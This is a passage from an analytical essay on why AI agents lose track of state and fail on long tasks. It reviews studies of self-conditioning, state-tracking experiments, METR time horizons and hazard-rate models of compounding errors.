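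Self-conditioning's contribution to failure in real agents is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of something they themselves had written. Such cascades do not show that the agent had become more error-prone in general, so these percentages are weak evidence of self-conditioning.

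Mistakes can also be useful to an agent that corrects them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in the same run where the agent had recovered from the earlier one. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type, and from 47.5% when the types differed. Runs in which an agent recovers once may simply be easier, but the agent could plausibly learn what to do next time from a correction in its context. The planted histories contained wrong totals and no corrections.

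### What reasoning changes

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models did not refer back to their old answers in their reasoning, which may be why those answers did little harm. Training may also matter, because planted errors still reduced the accuracy of Gemma 3 models that reasoned only when prompted to. That comparison is imperfect, since the Gemma models' earlier reasoning stayed in the context while the Qwen3 models' did not.

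Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words.

| Model | Longest list of words |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
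| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These are good results for a task on which larger open models had lost the total within 15 turns, but a model that receives the whole list can work through it in one go, whereas an agent learns new facts a few at a time and acts in between. Adding numbers is also unusually easy because the order does not matter. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with small matrices, which a model has to multiply in the right order, models without reasoning could not multiply even two. Reasoning again let models handle substantially more.

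Thinking does not protect a model from every kind of error in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem and one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On 13 competition mathematics problems from 2025, one wrong solution reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 52% to 19% and Qwen3-32B's from 55% to 31%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%. Telling the open models that the solution was wrong did not eliminate the drop in accuracy.

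Cheng and colleagues also found that the new answers to the Game of 24, a number puzzle, resembled the wrong ones in structure. The models reused parts of a solution even when they were free to start again.

So thinking can protect Qwen3 models from a history of wrong totals and still leave them vulnerable to a wrong solution. The most likely reason is that a model keeping a total can ignore nearly everything before its last answer, while a wrong solution concerns the problem the model is working on. Another difference is that most of the wrong solutions came from other models, although gpt-oss-20b also got worse when it repeatedly revised its own work. Rereading a mistaken plan or diagnosis probably harms an agent in a similar way, even though the agent has lost none of its earlier work.

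### A counter that held up

A simpler kind of state can last much longer. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed 400 records, one at a time and without thinking. Each record had a short code, two numbers to add and a random string to copy. The model also had to number its answers and write "DOUBLON" (French for "duplicate") if the code had appeared before.

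Serval scored these parts separately over 20 runs on each of two computers. The model never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps on either computer. Its errors in copying the code and adding the two numbers stayed rare, at roughly four per 1,000 steps on the first computer. It got worse only at recognising duplicates. Its error rate on that part, counting each run only up to its first such error, rose from 1.9 per 1,000 steps in the first half to 11 in the second.

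The duplicate errors are a fairly clear example of a model failing to use information in its context. The longest prompt filled about 60% of the window, so every earlier code was still there. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model did no worse late in the run than early on. It missed 20 of 80 repeats that came 150 steps after the original code, but only 8 of 80 that came 300 steps after, so distance alone can't explain the misses. It also reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half of the run and 39 times in the second, when it had many more earlier codes to confuse them with.

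Self-conditioning may not be needed to explain this. The rate of duplicate errors also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, although that left only five late errors on each machine.

### How extra text breaks the counter

Serval then inserted text before each record to see what the added text would disturb. The results below are from the second machine and include runs without the extra text for comparison.

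| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Copying or adding errors per 1,000 steps | First duplicate errors per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Irrelevant prose and codes | 20 of 20 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| List of codes already seen | 20 of 20 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| The task's rules again | 6 of 8 | 6.9 | 140 |

The irrelevant text broke the counter in every run and had little or no effect on copying and adding. The list of earlier codes gave the model the information it needed to spot duplicates and reduced those errors, but it also broke the counter. After the rules were repeated, a duplicate error followed within 25 steps in every run, even though repeating them is an obvious remedy for an agent that forgets its instructions. Eight runs are too few to say how general this is.

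Serval changed one of the model's answers so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and never corrected it. When each later message began with the last valid number, the model returned to the right count within two steps. The model therefore relied on the number in its own earlier answers rather than recounting the records.

Exact reminders also protected the counter against irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the irrelevant text alone caused a counter error in 15 of 20 runs. Adding a reminder of the count before every message reduced this to zero, while adding neutral text of the same length left 19 runs with errors. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs, four stayed correct afterwards, four recovered but later made another error, five never recovered, and two either recovered only briefly or ended too soon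 to tell. All the reminders came from a program that knew the true count, so this was an oracle intervention.

### Copying four numbers through 196 tool calls

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested gpt-oss-120b on a task that requires an agent to carry exact values from one tool call to the next. The agent computed MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short code called a digest. MD5 keeps four large numbers and updates them over 64 rounds. Each round takes three tool calls, and starting and finishing take four more, for a total of 196. One wrong digit early on changes the final digest completely, so the agent cannot guess it.

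In the main experiment, ordinary programs did all the arithmetic. The agent had to call them in order, copy the numbers correctly, and rearrange them after each round. For example, the fourth number moved to first place and the second moved to third. Any error in a completed run was therefore a bookkeeping error.

On the provider that hosted most of the successful work, 34 of 105 sessions produced a digest, and 21 of those digests were correct. Pai and Xian report this as a 62% success rate among completed runs. Only 20% of all sessions succeeded, but that figure is somewhat unfair because some of the sessions without a digest were aborted during development. Many of the others stopped early or looped. On another provider, the same model finished only two of 73 sessions, and both digests were wrong.

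The most common fresh error was in shifting the four numbers. The agent also repeated or dropped calls. In seven long runs it skipped rounds 40 to 47, and no successful run had this gap. All of these are lost state, because the agent either mixed up values it had just received or lost its place in the procedure.

To compare state errors with arithmetic errors, Pai and Xian replaced the programs with more copies of gpt-oss-120b. These copies sometimes got very large sums wrong, but each calculation ran three times, and taking the majority answer usually removed the error. Correcting all the remaining arithmetic did not fix a run in which the main agent had mixed up the four numbers. Pai and Xian conclude that tracking state is the harder part. The comparison favours arithmetic a little, since the models doing the arithmetic had three attempts at each calculation, while the main agent had only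 one attempt each time it copied the numbers. Pai and Xian also list the types of failure but don't give a count for each.

The agent's earlier reasoning mattered more than either kind of error. When the provider's software removed this reasoning from the context, the agent usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. It also failed when Pai and Xian put the same text in its visible messages instead of the channel the model normally uses for reasoning. Missing information cannot explain this second failure, because the text was still in the context, although Pai and Xian describe the reasoning channel as the model's working memory. The model may have struggled because its history no longer had the format it was trained on.

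### Why the studies do not contradict each other

Qwen3-8B kept Serval's counter for 400 steps, while much larger Qwen3 models in Sinha and colleagues' test had usually lost the running total by turn 15. Serval considers these results compatible because the total is harder to maintain. Each update to it requires a lookup and a different addition, whereas the counter always goes up by one, so a model can keep it right by continuing the pattern in its previous answers. Serval therefore calls the counter trivial and draws no conclusion from its stability alone. When an error was planted in the count, the model continued from it as reliably as from the correct count, which fits this explanation.

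Serval's explanation of why his result differs from Pai and Xian's is less convincing. He describes their round number as implicit, while his counter is written out at every step. But the MD5 agent writes the round number in two of its three tool calls each round. The skipped rounds also tend to fall in the same place, which looks more like cutting repetitive work short than forgetting a number.

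Clutter may be a better explanation. In the MD5 runs, long numbers and tool results separate each mention of the round number from the next, and in Serval's tests a few hundred extra tokens per message were enough to make a model lose count. Ordinary agents face at least as much clutter, since test logs and web pages separate mentions of a fact. They may therefore lose simple facts that the same model would keep in a test without clutter.

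### Results for newer models

Models released in 2026 still do worse as the number of steps increases, but the tests that include them are less pure tests of execution or use different tasks. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in design to Sinha and colleagues' test. In it, 15 open models were given a written list of arithmetic operations, each using results from earlier steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. The average includes several small models, but the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, also fell by more than 55 percentage points.

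Some of that decline comes from arithmetic, because repeated multiplication and division can produce awkward numbers. A variant of the test gives better evidence about state. Average accuracy fell by about 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. The models had written out their working, so they should have been able to find the earlier results. Panda and colleagues also found that many failed answers ended before completing all the steps, which resembles the MD5 agent's skipped rounds.

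Increasing model size does not seem to remove this weakness. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), models had to follow a fixed table of rules for moving from one state to the next. Larger models did better on short sequences but remained unstable on long ones.

Newer models are also limited when they cannot reason first. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that, without reasoning, the best models can reliably follow data through five or six linked steps. The study covers models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, according to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The limit is close to the six words Sinha and colleagues found for models from 2025, although the tasks differ.

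For models that use reasoning, the hardest tests also require planning. *LongCoT* contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, each made of small steps that frontier models can handle individually. When it was released, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. The model has to work out which steps to take, so a failure could come from a poor plan as easily as from losing an earlier result.

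The most recent models show a similar decline in *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where they write programs for 3D scenes in which one event has to cause the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (running in the Claude Code harness) each scored roughly a fifth as high with 13 stages as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in another harness, Codex CLI, so at least part of the decline depends on the software around the model. The tasks also require knowledge of mechanics and design, so the results cannot show how much of the decline comes from losing track of state.

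### How a model connects facts to things

Research on the internal workings of language models suggests how such mix-ups could arise. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) studied how a model that has read "Ann loves pie" later answers "Who loves pie?" The model can use position, since Ann and pie belong to the same entry in a list of people and foods. As the list gets longer, this signal becomes noisy for entries in the middle. Models compensate partly by using the word "pie" itself to find the right entry, and partly by using an internal pointer that leads directly to Ann.

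An agent's context often has many similar entries, such as two files called `dates.py` or several versions of a table. If the position signal is unclear and the names are almost the same, the model could plausibly connect a fact to the wrong entry.

Li and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to work out the order of some objects after a series of swaps. The models combined neighbouring swaps into larger changes, then combined those in turn, rather than following the swaps one at a time. Some first used a shortcut, checking whether the overall change was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. A model has a limited number of layers for this work before it must produce its next word. Writing down intermediate results lets it do more of this work, which fits the large gains from reasoning in Sinha and colleagues' tests.

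Neither study examined agents at work. The studies of failed runs discussed so far rely on what the agent wrote and did, and none traced a failure to one of these mechanisms. Serval likewise says that several mechanisms could produce the behaviour his planted error reveals. To trace the edit of the wrong `dates.py` to a mechanism, a researcher would need an open model and a record of its internal activity just before the edit. The researcher could then change the signal that connects the user's rule to the `billing` folder and see whether the agent chose the other file.

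## Whether compounding errors explain the limit on task length

If an agent runs a small risk of going wrong at each step, its chance of finishing a task shrinks as the task gets longer. A formula based on this idea roughly matches how agents' success declines, but it would match equally well whatever caused the errors, so the match doesn't show that agents fail because they lose track of state. Records of individual steps also contradict the formula's assumptions, because wrong steps come in clusters and software agents usually finish the task despite them.

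### Multiplying small risks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the result of one step doesn't affect the next, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. The agent gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps right with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 500 steps | Length at 50% success |
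|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |

If every step must succeed, an agent that is 99% accurate at each step completes about 90% of ten-step tasks but less than 1% of 500-step tasks. Cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate. Wang and colleagues describe this process qualitatively, saying that small error rates compound across dependent steps until agents almost always fail.

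The formula's least realistic assumption is that one wrong step ruins the task. A coding agent that makes a typo will often see a test fail and fix it, but the formula counts that run as a failure.

### Task length in human hours

Much of the data on success and task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to agents, and measures a task's length by the time people needed. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating each agent's chance of success to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's *time horizon*. An agent with a one-hour horizon may itself work for five minutes or for three hours on a task of that length.

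Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in METR's original 2025 results. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate is wide, from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

The time horizons of stronger models are harder to estimate because too few tasks are long enough for these models to fail. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes that set as nearly saturated. Some models have no estimate because METR has limited capacity and skips certain releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

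METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful. A horizon measured on tasks that a program can check may therefore be a poor guide to other work of the same length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the stronger claim that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI show much shorter horizons on real research tasks than the benchmark trends imply.

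Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A change in how quickly success falls as tasks get longer may thus come from measuring tasks in human time rather than from the agent's behaviour.

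### A half-life for agents

The formula pⁿ counts steps, but METR's tasks aren't divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of human working time and proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the chance of success declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon, T, is the agent's half-life. The chance of success on a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/T).

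Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, even if the second day is no harder than the first. This explains how an agent can do one day's work but not reliably do two.

A constant hazard also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. This is a fairly weak test, because METR reads both lengths off the same fitted curve.

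Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that an agent must complete all of them, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal comparison with other curves.

Ord also noticed that people do not fit a constant hazard rate. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the tasks around 12 hours long. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives this figure as 6.25% because he halves the success rate with each doubling of task length instead of squaring it, so the gap is wider than he suggests. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the average may combine experts who rarely fail with others who fail early.

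### Why long tasks do better than the half-life predicts

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution. In terms of the 50% horizon T, it gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

0.5^((t/T)^k)

The extra number, k, is the shape parameter. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people.

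Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because of this result. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but the consistency across models convinced him. The table compares the curves for an agent or person with a one-hour horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
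|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The value 0.6 is illustrative, since Hamilton's estimates vary and rest on limited data. METR's S-shaped curve fits about as well as the Weibull. Hamilton's comparison favoured the Weibull for seven language models and METR's curve for another seven. The two curves differ greatly at high reliability, where Ord finds that the Weibull gives a task length for 99% success that is a twentieth of what METR's curve implies.

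Hamilton interprets a falling hazard to mean that agents overcome problems as they go, and that people do this better. But METR's results don't establish this. They record whether an attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong, so they allow a comparison between short and long tasks but not between the start and end of a task. A falling hazard means only that agents fail long tasks less often than their results on short tasks would suggest.

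Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of three hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within each group.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 71% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 79% | 25% | 52% |
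| 4 hours | 40% | 0.4% | 20% |

The agent does not become more reliable on longer tasks, even though its success rate at four hours in the last column is higher than the 7% expected from a constant hazard. Nearly all its successes at four hours come from the easy group, where its hazard has not changed.

In a mixture, the overall hazard can fall even when each group's hazard rises with task length, as it might if agents lost more state as their histories grew. If k were 1.2 in both groups and the lengths for 50% success stayed the same, overall success would be 52% at one hour and 19% at four. The falling hazard in METR's data is therefore not evidence against lost state either.

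### How errors follow errors

Testing whether steps are independent requires labels for individual steps, which Rahman and colleagues have for their software and terminal runs. In software work, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. The formula pⁿ assumes that the error rate is the same after a correct step as after a wrong one.

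A slightly better description treats a run as moving between two conditions, "last step correct" and "last step wrong", with these rates as the probabilities of each move. A software agent that has just made a mistake has a 59.6% chance of getting the next step right, so its streaks of wrong steps last 1 / 0.596 = 1.7 steps on average. In the long run, the share of wrong steps is the rate of entering the "wrong" condition divided by the sum of the rates of entering and leaving it, which for software is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596), or 4.8%.

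| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Average spell of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Wrong steps, predicted | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Wrong steps, observed | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| 30-step runs with no wrong step, predicted | 40% | 20% |
| All runs with no wrong step, observed | 54% | 55% |

The predicted and observed shares of wrong steps agree because the rates come from the same steps. The share of runs without a wrong step is a better test, and the two-condition description fails it on the terminal runs. Those runs averaged 31 steps, and 55% had no wrong step, but the description predicts about 20% at that length. Some runs were shorter than average and so more likely to avoid wrong steps, but this can't explain the whole gap, because the description predicts 55% only for runs of about 11 steps.

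The likely reason is that some runs are much more prone to error than others, because the task is harder or the model weaker. Combining such runs can make errors seem to cause one another when they don't. Suppose four in five terminal runs contain no mistakes, while each step in the fifth has a 58% chance of being wrong, whatever came before. The step after a wrong one would then be wrong 58% of the time, because wrong steps occur only in the error-prone runs, but the step after a correct one would be wrong only 5.5% of the time, because most correct steps come from the error-free runs. These rates almost exactly match those observed for terminal work, even though no error in the example causes another.

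The difference between runs with mistakes and runs without them explains only part of the clustering of errors. If the runs with mistakes were about as long as the others, roughly 24% of their steps were wrong in terminal work and 9% in software work. If errors within those runs were independent, a wrong step would follow another 24% and 9% of the time, but the observed rates are 58% and 40%. The rest of the clustering may arise because error rates differ a good deal among the flawed runs, or because mistakes fall in one difficult stretch of a task.

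Some clustering surely comes from earlier errors. An agent that edits the wrong file and then spends two more steps improving the edit may get three wrong labels for one mistake. The LLM judge's labels also suggest that earlier errors cause later ones. It classed 58% of mistakes as root faults in the first third of a run and 39% in the last. But a judge that reads a run can only infer what caused each mistake, and the later a mistake comes, the more earlier mistakes the judge can attribute it to. Rahman and colleagues say that one wrong step makes the next 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong. This describes the error rates fairly, but they did not measure the effect of one step on another. Sinha and colleagues did measure such an effect, called self-conditioning, by planting wrong totals in a model's history.

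### Mistakes that agents survive

Software agents solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they made a mistake, but terminal agents did so in only 19%. (The 76% given earlier for software agents evidently covers a smaller set of runs, which a judge had sorted by whether the agent noticed the mistake.) Rahman and colleagues also report how many solved and failed runs contained a mistake, so we can calculate how often agents succeeded when they made no mistake.

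| | Solved after at least one wrong step | Solved with no wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 72% | about 77% |
| Terminal | 19% | about 51% |

Under the compounding formula, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. In software work, a mistake made surprisingly little difference to the outcome. With a 3.0% chance of error after each correct step and no recovery, 40% of 30-step software runs would succeed, but the agents in this collection solved about three quarters of their tasks.

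Terminal work fits the formula better, since a mistake there usually came before failure. But about half the terminal runs without a wrong step failed too. Harder tasks may also explain some of the difference between the columns, since they would cause more mistakes and more failures.

An agent can take a correct step after a mistake without repairing the damage. In the invented run about the shop's emails, the agent could sensibly read a test log while its unwanted edit remained in the `billing` folder. Rahman and colleagues therefore define recovery by whether the agent solves the task, not by whether it returns to correct steps. About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step labelled correct.

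Rahman and colleagues conclude that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely catch and reverse an early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. The recovery rates in terminal work support the first part of this conclusion. To support the second, Rahman and colleagues would need to compare error rates on short and long tasks, which they do not do.

The limit on task length should also depend on how many of its mistakes an agent can repair. If an agent became able to repair half of the mistakes that would otherwise make it fail, the formula would give about twice the task length at 50% success, the same as if it made half as many mistakes. Better tests could make those repairs possible without any improvement in the agent's memory or planning.

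### Sudden drops in success

Wang and colleagues' results seem to fit neither the half-life nor the falling hazard. As they lengthened tasks by adding subtasks, success held up or declined gradually at first, then fell sharply. The sharp drop came after very few added subtasks in web tasks, and after more in operating-system and database tasks. With the robot arm, success fell steeply almost from the start.

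| Robot-arm tasks | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second stage | 41% | 26% |
| Third stage | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

If the hazard were constant, the tasks in the second stage would have to be about 12 times as long as the shortest ones to lower GPT-5-mini's success rate from 93% to 41%, and about 36 times as long to explain Claude's drop. The tasks probably didn't grow that much, since Wang and colleagues' example is a robot that reliably moves one cube but fails when a task needs three steps in sequence. These multiples are rough, however. The percentages are consistent with nine tasks attempted three times each, so GPT-5-mini's 93% would mean two failures in 27 attempts, and one failure more or fewer would change its multiple considerably.

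Drops like these can occur without an overloaded memory. The robot-arm agent planned everything in advance and had no history to lose. The added subtasks may have needed abilities that a single movement does not, such as clearing a space before stacking cubes.

On the web and operating-system tasks, the first drop probably looks larger than it should because Wang and colleagues started only from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved. Some of those successes would have been lucky, and the model would not always repeat them even if the task stayed the same.

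Fixed limits, such as the 60-step maximum that ended one of the web runs, can also cause a sudden drop in success. An agent that needs about 15 steps per request can answer three requests within that limit but not five, however well it remembers them. A full context window could have a similar effect, and that failure might well involve lost state. The drop looks the same in both cases, so the record of the run is needed to tell which limit the agent reached.

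### Why the curve cannot identify the cause

Suppose an agent can fail at each step by losing state or for some other reason, such as a bad plan or a mistyped command. Its accuracy per step is the chance of avoiding both kinds of error. The formula uses only that combined accuracy, so agents that fail for very different reasons can have the same curve.

| Risk per step from lost state | Risk per step from other causes | Length at 50% success | Same, with perfect tracking of state |
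|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 69 steps | 77 steps |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 69 steps | 138 steps |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 69 steps | 693 steps |

All three agents have the same success rate as each other at each task length, so a developer could not tell them apart from the success curve alone. Perfect state tracking would barely help the first agent, but it would let the last work ten times as long.

More flexible curves don't identify the kind of error either. A shape parameter below 1 could come from agents repairing their own mistakes, from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, or from the time humans take being an uneven measure of difficulty. None of these explanations depends on the kind of error agents make. A steep decline within a task, like the one on LongDS-Bench, is also ambiguous, because an early coding bug can spoil later answers as easily as a forgotten rule can.

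Missing knowledge can produce the compounding curve even if an agent never slips. Suppose each step of a task requires one fact and the agent lacks 1% of the facts it might need. It will know every fact required for about half of all 69-step tasks. Averaged over many tasks, its success rate falls exactly as it would if it knew everything but slipped on 1% of steps. Ord may well be right to infer that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of them necessary, but this doesn't explain why agents fail at the subtasks.

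### Data that could separate the causes

Repeated attempts at the same task would distinguish slips from missing knowledge. In ten attempts, an agent that slips at random and succeeds half the time will almost certainly solve the task at least once, while an agent that lacks a necessary fact and can't find it will fail every time. Rahman and colleagues provide a little evidence from a small model they trained to pick the best of several recorded attempts, which raised success on Terminal-Bench 2 from 81.8% to 90.2%. Agents therefore sometimes solved tasks that they failed on other attempts, and missing knowledge alone can't explain those failures. The slips could have been of any kind, including lost state.

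To isolate the effect of lost state, researchers would have to change how much an agent must remember without changing the number of steps. Two versions of a 60-step task could use the same commands, but one might require the agent to remember two earlier facts and the other 20. If the agent succeeded less often on the second version, the number of steps could not be the reason. Joining separate tasks, as Wang and colleagues did on the web, allows a similar test. An agent that solves each of three unrelated tasks 90% of the time should solve all three 73% of the time if the tasks don't interfere with one another. A much lower rate would mean that combining the tasks caused failures, perhaps because the agent confused them or ran out of steps.

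A more direct test would give the agent the correct state at several task lengths. If lost state limits task length, this should help more on longer tasks, making the decline in success less steep. Badhe and colleagues' simulated warehouse comes closest to this test, although the agent there kept its own record of the state. Between 100 and 200 steps, accuracy fell by 10 points when the agent had the full history, but didn't fall when the record replaced that history. Poor tracking of state probably explains most of the decline with length in that task. However, the warehouse task requires little except remembering where things are, so the result can't be applied to METR's software tasks.

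Replaying runs could also show why errors cluster. Researchers could continue a run several times from the same point, sometimes after a wrong step and sometimes after a correct one, and compare how often the agent errs afterwards. They could then undo the wrong step's damage to the environment but leave the step in the agent's history. If the extra errors continued, the history would be causing them. If they stopped, the cause would be the damage, which better memory would not repair.
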